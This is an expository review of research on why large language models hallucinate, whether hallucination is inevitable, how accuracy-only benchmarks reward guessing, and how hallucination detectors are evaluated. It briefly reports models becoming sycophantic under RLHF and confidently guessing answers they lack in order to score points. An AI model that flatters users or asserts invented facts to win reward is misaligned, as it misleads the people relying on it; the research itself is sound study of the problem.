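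In pre-training, a model always continues genuine text, but in use it continues its own output, so one wrong token can lead to more. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write the example answers may include facts that the model did not learn in pre-training, which teaches it to assert things it does not know. The examples also usually demand a complete answer, so the model gets no practice in refusing or expressing uncertainty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can then make the model sycophantic.

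At inference, a model usually picks each token partly at random, because always taking the most probable text produces poor prose. More randomness makes improbable tokens more likely, including wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also list "over-confidence", by which they mean that a model attends too much to the words it has just written and too little to the source, rather than the more common meaning of stating doubtful answers as certain. The other causes they list at this stage are a mathematical limit on the word probabilities that a model's final layer can express, and failures of reasoning, such as being unable to reverse a known fact.

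### The evidence for each cause

The evidence varies widely in strength, as a few of the causes show.

| Cause | What Huang and colleagues offer as evidence |
|---|---|
| Rare facts | Studies in which accuracy rises with the number of relevant training documents or the popularity of the topic |
| New facts in fine-tuning | An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues that followed models as they learned such facts |
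| No practice in refusing | A description of ordinary fine-tuning, with citations but no measured effect |
| Random sampling | Studies in which more randomness went with more hallucination |
| Predicting text only from left to right | A possible risk, which they qualify with "potentially" |

The fine-tuning experiment is the most direct evidence in the table. Huang and colleagues report that the models struggled to learn new facts and hallucinated more as they learned them. Kalai and colleagues' summary of the same study, unlike the survey, includes the finding that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and that the rate rises only later.

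Huang and colleagues call data the "principal contributors" to hallucination, but they do not measure the causes against one another. Their stages also overlap, since they cite the fine-tuning experiment as evidence of both bad data and bad training.

DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday suggest why it would be hard to rank the causes of hallucination. Random sampling explains why the date changed between attempts, but not why the model gave a date at all. Without sampling, it would presumably have repeated one wrong date. The error occurred only because the model both lacked the fact and failed to abstain, so it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

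### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues begin with an ideal case in which the training data contain no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Both versions prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard, in a certain sense, as recognizing them. The simplest form of the argument leaves out prompts:

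1. Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text contains only valid ones. A base model, which has been through pre-training only, gives every statement a probability. Its error rate, *err*, is the total probability it gives to errors.
2. Set up a yes-or-no test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the items come from the distribution of the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.
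3. Use the base model to take the test. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, count this as the answer "valid". Otherwise count it as "error". Let *m* be the share of items that it misclassifies.

For any base model, it then follows that:

*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and those statements' total share of real text.

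The proof considers two kinds of misclassification separately. When the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Such mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to *err* as to *m*. When the model classifies a valid statement as an error, it gives too little probability to real text. If δ is small, the model must still place about the right total probability below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can receive at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

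Birthdays that never appear in the training data are the clearest case. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern distinguishes the right date from the others. The misclassification rate can therefore approach one half, which raises the bound toward 100%.

Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of calibration in an unusual sense. It measures whether the model's output resembles real text overall, not whether the model's confidence in an answer matches how often it is right. Pre-training pushes δ toward zero because, if δ were large, raising or lowering the probability of all the statements above the threshold together could reduce the training loss.

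A model may also misclassify statements because its design doesn't suit the task. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If half the prompts begin with "She" and should end with "her mind", and half begin with "He" and should end with "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues explain errors in letter counting similarly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word in chunks rather than as individual letters.

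### Facts that appear once

The general bound does not give the rate at which a model will hallucinate on a given kind of fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already estimated this rate for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that imitates real text well will produce many sentences like this, and most of them will be false.

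They assume *n* independently sampled training documents, each with at most one such fact and no falsehoods. *MF* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. With a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ *MF* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

The result relies on a statistical estimate that I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing. The share of samples that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next sample will be something new. Kalai and Vempala also assume that, on average, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

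Their framework has no separate notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that a "fact" in this framework is anything that the distribution of training documents can contain. According to the paper, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so a true statement could count as a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". In their version, each question has a single right answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others. The training data give either that answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm gives a base model for which:

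*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

That summary ignores the correction terms, which can be large. With 364 wrong dates and a million training examples, they lower the bound by about 12 percentage points, from 20% to about 8%, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples the bound is about 18%, and with 10,000 the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays near *sr*, so the bound cannot be much higher in general.

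Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the effect. A base model learns to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in the data, not whenever it lacks the answer. If it abstained on every unfamiliar question, its output would no longer resemble the data, and δ would grow.

Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But the bound does not cover some of the best-known errors, such as invented publications. Publications usually appear many times in training data, in CVs, indexes and other papers' reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The *Nature* version suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The bound probably does not cover Huang and colleagues' phenylketonuria example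 either, since the cause of a well-known genetic disease surely appears in more than one training document.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because later training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do conclude that it is inevitable in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a computable function from input strings to output strings, and define hallucination by comparing the model's outputs with those of an always correct function *f*. Cossio later borrowed this definition.

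Their proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list the models in a set, including every stage of their training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. They then define *f* so that its output for *s*₀ differs from that of *h*₀, its output for *s*₁ differs from that of *h*₁, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. If the correct output for each input *s*ᵢ instead differs from the outputs of all the models from *h*₀ to *h*ᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

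The proof constructs *f* specifically to make the models on the list fail, so it does not show that they must be wrong about birthdays or court cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain hallucinations on problems a model can compute. The problems they identify as prone to hallucination include listing all strings of a given length and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. They also state that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive information from a database or another external source.

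In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply that a model can err on infinitely many inputs and still err rarely. Questions more than a billion characters long, for example, form an infinite set, but nobody asks them. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be arbitrarily close to zero, given good enough data and algorithms and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. The diagonal argument therefore does not imply that models must hallucinate often in practice, but the proof does not show that anyone could collect enough data. It assumes no pattern in the truth that would let a model learn from fewer examples.

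Xu and colleagues are also inconsistent about abstention. Their definition usually counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, but later in the paper they say a model that never answers does not hallucinate. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. They repeat the point about abstention in OpenAI's summary of the paper.

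The example refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but few people would want such a limited assistant. Bowen Xu argues that abstention cannot replace generalization. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never seen the question. But a system that generalizes will sometimes make mistakes, because the future may not resemble its experience.

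These positions are closer than their titles suggest. A general-purpose model will make some mistakes, including confident ones that abstaining would not prevent, but that doesn't mean it must invent a stranger's birthday when it has little idea of the answer.

### Grading that rewards guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, the way benchmarks award points gives developers a reason not to make models abstain more often, even if the models can. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Because the set of plausible responses is finite and includes a correct one, at least one response has a chance above zero of earning the point.

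"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still favor guessing. A "fair" response that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, while one that does not help the user gets 3 or 4. Several benchmarks also use language models as judges, and these judges sometimes accept wrong answers, so a wrong guess may still earn points.

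The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, because its expected score from answering is −0.2. The September 2025 paper misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.

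The *Nature* paper also reports how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA when the prompts did not mention scoring. The last two rows of the table show those results with the penalties applied, in points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not answered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score at *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −46.4 | −209.8 |

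o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Under the penalties, both models score below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% versus 20.2%). Abstention, rather than less knowledge, therefore explains its lower accuracy in the first test.

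Penalties for wrong answers predate the paper, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Some versions of the American SAT used them, and hallucination researchers had already studied them. The paper's new proposals are to tell the model the rule, which it calls an "open rubric", and to apply the rule to mainstream tests such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Kalai and colleagues argue that a separate hallucination benchmark would do little while the tests that most developers care about still reward guessing.

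### Tests of the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule changes which methods look worthwhile. They gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the mean score without and with this check.

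| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check looks harmful when only accuracy counts but helpful when errors lose a point. This is partly because withholding answers cannot be expected to raise accuracy when abstentions count as wrong. Under the one-point penalty, the check raised all four scores even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. Mentioning it also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's penalized score from 0.05 to 0.18.

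Kalai and colleagues also report that their method helped when errors carried no penalty and they told the model so in the prompt. In that condition, however, they replaced the check with a prompt that asked the model to choose the better of its two answers, so the result does not show that a method based on abstention can improve accuracy.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested four open models under stated scoring rules. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by never answering. A model can abstain often and still answer questions on which its chance of being right is below the threshold.

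Such tests also depend on how researchers recognize an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a language-model grader agreed with the reference labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 83.8% for a program that matched words by fixed rules. Using the program instead changed the paper's decisions on two hypotheses.

The *Nature* experiment compares ways of prompting finished models, so it does not test the broader claim that accuracy-based benchmarks are one reason hallucination has persisted. A direct test would train or select otherwise similar models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess. A strong version of the claim is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini. OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than an older model, so leaderboard rankings evidently do not determine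 every release decision.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some signal above noise, whereas even a blind guess on a multiple-choice test has a fair chance of earning a point. A blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 attempts, and a blind guess at a dissertation title is almost never right. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest when a model has partial knowledge. It explains wholly invented titles less well, unless the habit of answering carries over from other questions.

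The same paper suggests that such carry-over happens, citing a result by Yin that links reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to hallucinations about tools. A reward for correct numbers does not encourage a model to decline to answer, and the habit of always answering may spread to tasks where the model should decline. Such rewards act more directly than leaderboards, because they change the model itself, while leaderboards affect which model a company releases.

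Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, which divides replies into correct, wrong and abstaining, leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess" and treats a biography with one false detail the same as one with ten. They also note that tests with stated penalties differ from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers.

### Refusal and evaluation in the surveys

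The surveys had already identified part of the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. Huang and colleagues made a similar criticism when they wrote about the lack of practice in refusing, but they located the fault in the training examples. A developer could correct that fault by adding examples of refusal. If abstentions then lowered the model's accuracy, the developer would have a reason to remove some of those examples.

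Huang and colleagues do not include the way developers score models among their causes of hallucination. They present benchmarks as a way to measure hallucination and evaluate detection methods, not as something that could affect how models behave. Zhang and colleagues even list an "I don't know" reply among the faults of language models. That criticism can be fair when the model could have answered correctly, and it shows that abstaining has drawbacks that a simple penalty for errors leaves out.

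The incentive account also does not replace the three stages. Developers choose data, training methods and settings partly by their effect on scores, so grading can help explain why faults at any stage persist. But grading does not explain imitative falsehoods. A model that learned from its training data that Edison invented the light bulb would give that answer under any scoring rule if it were confident enough.

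Later reviews have taken up these ideas unevenly. In August 2025, a month before Kalai and colleagues' paper, Cossio adopted the theorem of Xu and colleagues and called hallucination an innate limitation of computable models. Cossio concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination, and that retrieval and human intervention are essential. This advice is sensible, but it does not depend on the theorem, which covers problems that most users never pose.

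*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about right-or-wrong grading in a section on guessing incentives. It says that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, and that guessing is a "rational" strategy that amplifies it. Kalai and colleagues accept a statistical minimum for base models but deny that one applies to every model, so the review combines two accounts that partly disagree. It names eight benchmarks, all from the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, but omits WildBench, the only one of the ten that gives any credit for abstaining.

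Lamba and colleagues, who searched for papers published between 2020 and 2025, acknowledge that causes of hallucination can interact across stages, as when incomplete training data combine with unstable decoding. They also assess benchmarks against 15 criteria to judge how well each one measures and diagnoses hallucination. Their three-stage scheme has no separate category for how a benchmark affects the models that developers build to score well on it.

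## Surveys of detection and claim-level verification

A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers works only if someone can recognize them, as SimpleQA's answer key allows. Detection methods try to find hallucinations in text that has no answer key, such as a biography or medical summary that a user has just requested. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 of these methods, about three-quarters of which target large language models.

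### How the surveys sort detectors

Surveys sort hallucination detectors by the access they need and the signal they use. A "black-box" detector reads only the text a model produces, so it works with any chatbot. A "white-box" detector also needs the probability the model gave to each token, or the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). Companies that sell access to a model often keep these private.

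| Signal | What the detector does | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | Compares the output with a document, an encyclopedia or search results | Text | Poor evidence gives poor verdicts |
| Agreement among samples | Asks the model the same question several times and looks for contradictions | Text | Misses subtle factual errors |
| Uncertainty | Looks for improbable tokens or for signs of doubt in the activations | Token probabilities or activations | Misses confident errors |

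The weaknesses in the table come from Alansari and Luqman, who also describe two other groups of detectors. Learning-based detectors are classifiers trained on labeled examples, and embedding-based detectors compare numerical representations of meaning. These two groups are based on how a detector is built, so they overlap with the others. For example, Qi and colleagues cover a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict how much the model's answers would vary in meaning. It could reasonably go under learning, uncertainty or agreement.

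Lamba and colleagues sort detectors by the stage of a model's development that supplies the signal. They observe that most methods check the output without diagnosing what went wrong inside the model.

### Source errors and world errors

Qi and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from factuality, calling them "source faithfulness" and "world factuality". A summary can have both, only one or neither.

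To find source errors, a detector can compare the output with the whole input, or turn a summary into questions and check whether the article supports the same answers. To find world errors, it needs an encyclopedia, a web search or another language model's knowledge. Qi and colleagues warn that relying on another model risks "circular verification", because that model can hallucinate too.

They also ran four detectors on four news summaries, one for each combination. Three of the detectors used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old.

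| Summary | Faithful? | True? | WeCheck | SelfCheckGPT | HaluEval's prompt | FacTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A footballer's votes for an award | Yes | Yes | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| A coach's name, copied from an article that has it wrong | Yes | No | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| A chameleon found in Cardiff, when the article names only the park | No | Yes | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
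| A robbery placed in the wrong town | No | No | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

The detectors did not all agree on any of the four summaries. HaluEval's prompt accepted all four. Qi and colleagues point out that FacTool, which searches the web, caught both false summaries but also rejected the one with nothing wrong. WeCheck's verdicts matched the facts on all four, which surprised Qi and colleagues. Random guessing would get all four right about once in 16 attempts, so the test illustrates disagreement but cannot rank the detectors.

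Fact-checking is an older field with much the same aim as hallucination detection. Qi and colleagues consider it simpler than hallucination evaluation, since it usually means deciding whether a single claim is true. The methods have largely converged, but fact-checking researchers mostly start from one sentence written by a person, while a hallucination detector may receive a page of model output not yet divided into claims. Qi and colleagues also note that if a fact-checker may consult only one given source, the result measures faithfulness to that source.

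### Claim-level verification

A long reply usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole reply is not very informative. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that even one sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They asked models for biographies and checked each piece of information against Wikipedia. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, does something similar with Google Search. The general procedure has five steps:

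1. A language model splits the reply into short claims. A sentence calling Mary I the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon yields one claim about each parent.
2. The checker sets aside claims that are irrelevant or that no evidence could settle.
3. For each remaining claim, it retrieves passages from an encyclopedia or the web.
4. A language model reads the claim and the passages and decides whether they support it.
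5. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

How a reply is split into claims affects its score because every claim counts equally. Suppose a reply has one true sentence and one false one. If the software splits the true sentence into five claims and leaves the false one whole, the reply scores 83% instead of 50%. Splitting can also remove the context needed to check a claim. For example, nobody can check "He won it again the next year" without knowing who won what. Qi and colleagues regard the best size for a claim as an open question that depends on the task.

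Filtering out claims can change a checker's results. Min and colleagues' annotators marked some claims as irrelevant, often because they depended on an earlier claim that was unsupported. The instructions describe these as claims to remove, but the published figures appear to include them in the total. PerplexityAI, a system with web search, scored 71.5%, but would score about 85% without the irrelevant claims. Other checkers filter to save money. Factcheck-GPT uses a search engine only for claims that seem important, so it can miss a false claim that looks trivial.

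Retrieval fails when the evidence is missing, so "unsupported" is a much weaker verdict than "false". PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, and the annotators marked this as unsupported because his Wikipedia page did not mention it, though the claim may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. Seven conflicted with the page as a whole, often because it lacked a fact it should have included if the claim were true. Five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia itself, and three were annotators' mistakes.

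The judging step is hard to assess from published error rates. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automated version, but this is the gap between its overall score for a model and the human score, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Labeling claims at random would give every model 50%, which is 7.5 points from the 42.5% that human annotators gave InstructGPT. The low figure also depends on choosing the right judge for each model. A judge built on LLaMA was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT's biographies and 9.9 points for PerplexityAI's, while a ChatGPT judge was off by 6.8 and 0.8 points respectively. Someone testing a new model cannot know in advance which judge to trust, and Min and colleagues advise using both.

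### Combining the verdicts

For a reply *y* with a set of claims *A* and a knowledge source *C*, Min and colleagues define:

*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Equal weighting is the hardest to defend, because an invented criminal conviction lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name does.

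FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less, and abstentions do not count. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

F1@K, the general form of the F1@32 score that Bang and colleagues use in HalluLens, also rewards quantity. If *S* of a reply's *N* claims have support, then:

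precision = *S*/*N*

recall@K = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

Suppose a reply makes 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and *K* is 32. Precision is 15/20 = 0.75, recall is 15/32 = 0.47, and F1@32 is 0.58.

"Recall" is a loose term here, because it measures how close the reply comes to a quota of supported facts, not how many of the important facts it includes. Fifteen trivial facts therefore count as much as 15 central ones. The choice of quota can also change which reply scores higher. A second reply with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has an F1@32 of 0.67, which is higher than the first reply's score even though the second contains 16 unsupported claims instead of five. With *K* at 15, the first reply scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.75.

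Researchers choose different quotas. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to write more factual long answers, reports F1@100, under which the first reply would score 0.25. It also replaces SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia to save money. The resulting counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, so the switch had more effect on unsupported claims, which a hallucination test is meant to find.

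### Semantic entropy

Claim-level verification needs a trustworthy source, and checking claims by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. Semantic entropy, the best-known alternative, needs no source. Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary wrong answers.

The method samples several answers, often ten, and uses a language model to group those with the same meaning. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" go in one group, so differences in wording do not count as disagreement. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*, then:

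*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> log *p*<sub>c</sub>

If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If seven fall in one group, two in another and one in a third, *H* is 0.80, using natural logarithms. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday give log 3, or 1.10, the highest value possible with three answers. A developer sets a threshold and treats answers with a higher *H* as suspect.

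Semantic entropy measures disagreement rather than error, so it is 0 for errors that a model repeats consistently, such as the Edison claim. It can also reach its maximum when every answer is correct, since a model asked to name any Nobel laureate might give ten different ones. Long replies have to be broken into claims first, because two biographies of the same person almost never have exactly the same meaning, and this brings back the problems of splitting.

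The method also shows that the surveys' categories are loose. It could count as a check for agreement because it compares several answers, or as a measure of uncertainty because it computes an entropy from them. Qi and colleagues classify it under uncertainty, but they classify SelfCheckGPT, which also samples several answers, under consistency. Agnimo and colleagues classify it as white-box because their version uses token probabilities, but a version that counts the answers in each group needs only text.

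### Word overlap as an answer key

Survey writers are cautious about any single detector but fairly optimistic about detection as a whole. Alansari and Luqman describe learning-based detectors as accurate and embedding-based detectors as robust at finding differences in meaning, given good data, and they recommend combining methods. Several teams have since re-tested detectors under stricter conditions. Most of this work concerns agreement, uncertainty and activations, so it largely omits claim-level verification.

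The usual measure in these tests is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

To calculate it, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have labeled an answer as hallucinated if its score on ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, falls below a threshold. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared these labels with human judgments. Three people judged each of 200 answers by Mistral-7B to questions from Google searches, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.80). ROUGE flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, also flagged 96% of the wrong answers, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. At one point the paper's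 text describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing errors, but its own table shows the reverse.

The sample probably exaggerates the difference, because the team selected it to balance cases in which ROUGE and the language model disagreed. ROUGE is still flawed, because answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below its threshold, whether or not they were correct. A detector that responds to length would therefore appear accurate when judged by ROUGE.

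Janiak and colleagues then relabeled the answers with GPT-4o-mini and rescored six detectors. The largest drop was for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model. Its AUROC for Mistral on the Google questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is only slightly better than chance. They report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divided the difference by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%.

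The paper's title fits some detectors much better than others. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better on average under the new labels than under ROUGE. Semantic entropy also had the highest average of the six for both models, at 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral.

Janiak and colleagues also tested a very simple detector, the average length of a model's sampled answers. When the prompts included worked examples, it scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 and 0.73, so comparing the answers' meanings brought a modest gain. Both sets of labels also count refusals as hallucinations, so the scores partly reflect how well the detectors flag answers such as "I don't know".

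### When annotators disagree

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition in which 42 teams tried to detect hallucinations in short translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions. Five annotators judged whether each of 4,000 outputs contained only information that a reference text supported, and the majority decided the label.

The best system classified 84.7% of items correctly in one track and 81.3% in the other, compared with 59% and 63% for always answering "not a hallucination". But the annotators split three to two on roughly 30% of the items. In one case, they could reasonably differ over whether "cigarette" implies tobacco.

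A system that classified every clear item correctly and guessed at random on the rest would be right about 85% of the time. Mickus and colleagues note that the top scores are consistent with this, though they do not show that the systems behaved that way. If the systems did, much of the remaining error would reflect the labels, since five other annotators might have produced a different majority. The competition therefore also scored how well each system's confidence matched the proportion of annotators who saw a hallucination. That proportion seems a better target for ambiguous items than a yes-or-no label.

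In the second track, teams had access to the models that generated the outputs. This access did not seem to help, but few teams tried to examine the models' internals and the two tracks used different items, so the result is weak evidence against white-box detection.

### Detectors that read activations

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) run a larger test of white-box detection in *PARALLAX*, with 22 detectors, 12 models and six datasets. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval, put the correct and hallucinated answers in the prompt. A simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without access to the model. A detector's high score on HaluEval may therefore reflect wording rather than any sign of doubt inside the model.

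On HaluBench, where the prompts do not contain the answers, two classifiers trained on activations with labeled examples reached about 0.91, while detectors that used no labels were near chance. This fits *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), which proves that learning to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone is as hard as a classic problem known to be intractable in general. Reliable detection becomes possible when the training data also includes labeled errors.

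*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that all the detectors it analyzed performed close to randomly on data unlike their training data. Alansari and Luqman describe learning-based detectors as accurate, but that accuracy also depends on the new text resembling the training data.

On RAGTruth, all 22 detectors in *PARALLAX* scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as evidence that the benchmark is unsolved, but a mismatch between models may be a simpler explanation. The full set of detectors was run on Llama-3.3-70B, whereas RAGTruth's annotated answers came from older models. If the detectors read Llama's activations as it processed those answers, they were using one model's activations to estimate another model's uncertainty.

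### Forty-six measures of uncertainty

Agnimo and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, which were among the models that generated RAGTruth's answers. The drawback is that all three are small and old. The team tested 46 measures of uncertainty on RAGTruth and on the three HalluLens tasks.

No measure was reliable across all models and datasets. The team ranked the measures for each combination of model and dataset and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model on different datasets, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13. A developer who picks the best detector on short factual questions therefore learns almost nothing about which will be best on summaries. Rankings were more similar between models on the same dataset, with average taus from 0.30 to 0.71.

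Here too, answer length was a strong predictor of hallucination. For the larger Llama model on RAGTruth, counting the tokens in an answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty measure. The model hallucinated in 27% of its shortest answers and 85% of its longest, partly because a single unsupported phrase is enough to mark a whole answer as hallucinated. Among answers of similar length, the token count was nearly useless, while some uncertainty measures remained informative for Mistral. Semantic entropy, the steadiest detector in *The Illusion of Progress*, was not among the seven detectors with the highest average scores.

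Some papers evaluate the metrics and benchmarks used in hallucination detection. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025), by Kulkarni and colleagues, tested six sets of detection metrics on the output of 37 models and found that they often failed to match human judgments. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, listed the properties a good detection benchmark should have, found no existing benchmark that had them all, and proposed a new one.

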